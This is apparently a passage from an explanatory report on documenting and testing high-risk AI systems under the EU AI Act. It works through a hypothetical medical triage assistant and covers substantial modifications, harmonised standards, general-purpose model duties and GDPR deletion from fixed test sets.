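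Often nobody outside the company checks this file before the system goes on sale, because Article 43 requires providers of most Annex III systems to assess their own systems without a notified body, the Act's term for an outside assessor. Without that outside check, a signed report proves who took responsibility for a result, but it doesn't prove that the test was hard enough.

The Act uses "log" for both the records of tests in Annex IV and the automatic records of a system's operation in Article 12. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the operational logs must help to identify dangerous situations and possible substantial modifications, and support monitoring. For the triage system, they would show which version assessed a patient and what it recommended, which even a complete test record would not include.

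Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and to keep its performance consistent throughout its life. A fixed set can show whether a new version still reaches the declared 94%, but the score on the old cases will not change if patients start describing different symptoms. Article 72 therefore requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance in use. Hospitals and other organisations that use the system hold much of this data, so providers will need to arrange access to it. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

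Article 18 requires a provider that puts a system on the market in December 2027 to keep the documentation until December 2037, much longer than suppliers usually keep a model available. By then, an inspector may have only the stored outputs, and can regrade them only if someone has also kept the grader and a program that can run it.

### When an update needs a new assessment

A conformity assessment checks, before sale, whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid some repeat assessments by documenting future changes in the first assessment, much as Imvaria did in its US change control plan.

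Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, work through a change to an invented assistant that assesses patients' symptoms and ranks their urgency. The assistant runs on another company's language model, which that company retrains. The first column below shows a planned update to the same assistant, and the second follows their example. All the numbers are hypothetical.

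| | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The assistant automatically lowers its cutoff for "urgent" from 0.40 to 0.37 | The supplier retrains the language model |
| First assessment | The provider documented monthly cutoff changes between 0.30 and 0.50, and the test each one must pass | The provider did not plan for a retrained model |
| Urgent cases found | 470 of 500 (interval 91.6% to 95.8%, limit 90%) | 478 of 500 (interval 93.4% to 97.1%) |
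| Next step | Sign and file the report, with no new assessment | Return to the last validated version and start a new assessment |

The retrained model scores better but falls outside the plan. A cutoff of 0.28 would also fall outside it, even if the assistant passed every test.

Khan and Saeed treat the retraining as substantial because it changes how the assistant ranks patients and when it escalates a case. They recommend tests on held-out cases and patient subgroups, a comparison with the old baseline and a new risk assessment. A result of 478 out of 500 may not be enough for the provider to show that the system still complies, because the 500 cases may include too few non-native speakers, a group that Khan and Saeed's example data underrepresent. The new model could be worse for these patients even if it is better on average.

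The planned update carries its own risk if the assistant adjusts its cutoff using confirmed diagnoses and only the patients it sends to a doctor get one. The data would then leave out urgent patients it told to stay at home. Article 15 requires providers to reduce this kind of problem, known as a feedback loop. A locked set with independent diagnoses could reveal the resulting errors, and following up a random sample of patients who stayed at home would give the assistant better data.

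The law leaves several questions open:

- **How detailed must the plan be?** Khan and Saeed point out that the Act does not specify this. "We will improve the model" is surely too vague, but a provider cannot describe every future setting either.
- **Does the exception cover updates that engineers make by hand?** Article 43 grants it to systems that "continue to learn" after sale, and Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this learning as automatic adaptation. The definition in Article 3(23) has no such limit, so a provider that retrains its model every six months has a reasonable argument but no certainty.
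- **How likely must an effect on compliance be?** The definition covers changes that affect compliance, while the recital covers those that "may affect" it. Under the second wording, almost any new language model could count.
- **How does the rule fit with medical device law?** Khan and Saeed find no directly equivalent concept there, so a company may have to judge one update by two standards.

Khan and Saeed propose that, until standards settle the matter, retraining should count as a substantial modification if it changes clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. This rule is cautious about patient safety, but it could require a new assessment even when retraining clearly improves performance. Providers would then have a strong reason to plan updates in detail at the first assessment, and perhaps to delay any they had not planned.

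A provider can return to the old version only if the supplier still offers it. The amended Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier covering information, technical access and other help. Khan and Saeed warn that a provider may be unable to force a foreign supplier to hand over documents, and recommend making them a condition of purchase. The same contract should cover notice of updates and a period when both versions are available, so that the provider can compare them on the same day.

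### Waiting for harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are technical documents that set out specific methods for meeting the Act's general duties. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is working on them. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a June 2025 talk by the head of one of the committee's working groups, discussed the data requirements.

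The standards are late, and the Digital Omnibus gives this as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In September 2026, Khan and Saeed still treated the standards they needed as pending. The duties now have fixed start dates, so they will begin even if the standards are delayed again.

Without a standard, the provider has to describe in detail how it met each requirement. Providers of biometric systems must also use a notified body instead of assessing themselves. For now, companies can consult national guidance. For example, the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a section on substantial modification. But a provider that builds its test set now may have to revise it when the standards arrive. A bridge run would then link the new scores to the old ones.

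### Records for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the triage assistant, have separate duties that do not depend on the postponed dates. The Commission has been able to inspect these companies since August 2026. They must document their models' testing and evaluation results for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the models. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists these as separate sets of documents, in Annexes XI and XII. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them with up-to-date methods and document tests in which people try to make the model misbehave.

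These records describe the model, not the triage assistant built on it, so the provider still needs its own golden set. The provider could use the records to help choose cases, for example if they show that the model is weaker in some languages.

The Digital Omnibus puts many products under the Commission's AI Office when the same company develops both the model and the product. Exceptions include medical devices and other Annex I products. The office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also order a company to give it access to the system and to keep data that the office considers necessary for an investigation.

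### Personal data and the right to deletion

A golden set drawn from real use often contains personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have such data deleted in some circumstances, and the AI Act does not remove that right. But deleting a case changes a set that the team meant to keep fixed.

The AI Act's ten-year rule is a weak reason to refuse a patient's erasure request. The GDPR lets a company keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation, but Article 18 of the AI Act covers documentation, and Annex IV requires information about the test data, not a copy of every case. Test logs are less clear, because Annex IV includes them and they may contain a patient's own words.

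The new Article 4a sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, that a provider uses to detect and correct bias. The provider may use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Other parties may not have access to the data, which seems to rule out an outside custodian for this kind of test set. Health data that a medical product processes for other reasons need their own legal basis under the GDPR.

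The best protection is to keep personal data out of the set. A team can rewrite a real message with a different name, age and place but keep the medical problem the same. Replacing the name with a code is not enough, because someone with the key can still identify the person. The team should run the system on a sample of originals and their rewrites before it deletes the originals. If the system passes 90% of the originals and 97% of the rewrites, the rewriting has probably made the cases easier.

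If the set has to contain real data, the team should keep a separate, restricted list of which cases belong to which person. Without that list, the team cannot find a person's cases when they ask for deletion. The stored outputs, judge's comments and backups may contain the same details, so the team has to search those too.

Deleting a few cases usually changes a comparison very little. In the bank's suite of 300 complaints, version A passed 279 and version B passed 285. If a customer has two complaints deleted that both versions passed, the scores become 277 and 283 out of 298. These still round to 93.0% and 95.0%. B still passes 11 cases that A failed and fails five that A passed. The bank can calculate this from its stored verdicts without running either model. It then issues a new version of the set and records the identifiers of the deleted complaints, the date and the reason.

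The deletion limits later audits, because nobody can regrade those two cases. If the team hashed each case separately, an auditor can still check the other 298 against the old set's fingerprint. But someone who guesses the text of a short deleted message can confirm the guess from its hash. To prevent this, the team can add a long random value to each case before hashing it, and delete that value along with the message.

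Many deletions could make the set unrepresentative, especially if they all come from one group. A team can keep reserve cases of each type and run both versions on any replacement. It can also set an expiry date for each case containing personal data and replace these cases on schedule, to avoid rebuilding half the set at once. Health data may carry further limits. In Khan and Saeed's example, the data permit confines the records to a secure environment and allows their use only to train and evaluate the triage model, so the provider could not simply copy them into its own archive for ten years.

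### Common records or more paperwork

The Act lists what the documentation must contain but mostly leaves the format to the provider, so two companies could both comply and still produce files that an inspector cannot easily compare. The Digital Omnibus provides for a simplified form for smaller companies, which notified bodies must accept, but it does not create a common format for test results.

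A common format for records could save work. Khan and Saeed's triage assistant comes under the AI Act, medical device law, the GDPR and EU rules on health data. They propose a set of linked records that would let companies reuse the same evidence for all of these. They also prefer shared help for small developers to exemptions, because they think exemptions would create two standards of safety. A common format could also help authorities trace faults. If ten hospital products all record the exact version of the language model they use, authorities that find a fault in one could identify which of the others to check.

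The main objection is that companies may get better at producing records without making their products safer. A provider could sign and date a flawless report on an easy test. Good records can also leave out the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss many failures that arise between people and AI, such as unclear roles or poor handovers. The triage assistant's log might show that it marked a patient urgent at 14:05, but not that the nurse and the doctor each thought the other was dealing with the patient. Record-keeping also takes time away from other work, and the Digital Omnibus acknowledges that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected.

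There is no evidence yet on which effect will be larger, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Khan and Saeed illustrate their framework with two constructed cases and have not tested whether it improves compliance or patient safety.

The objection is more convincing against long documents than against a few facts that can count against the provider. An inspector has a good chance of recognising an easy test if they know when the provider set its threshold, how many runs failed, where the cases came from and how accuracy differs between groups. For important systems, the inspector should also bring new cases, as the validator did at the invented bank.
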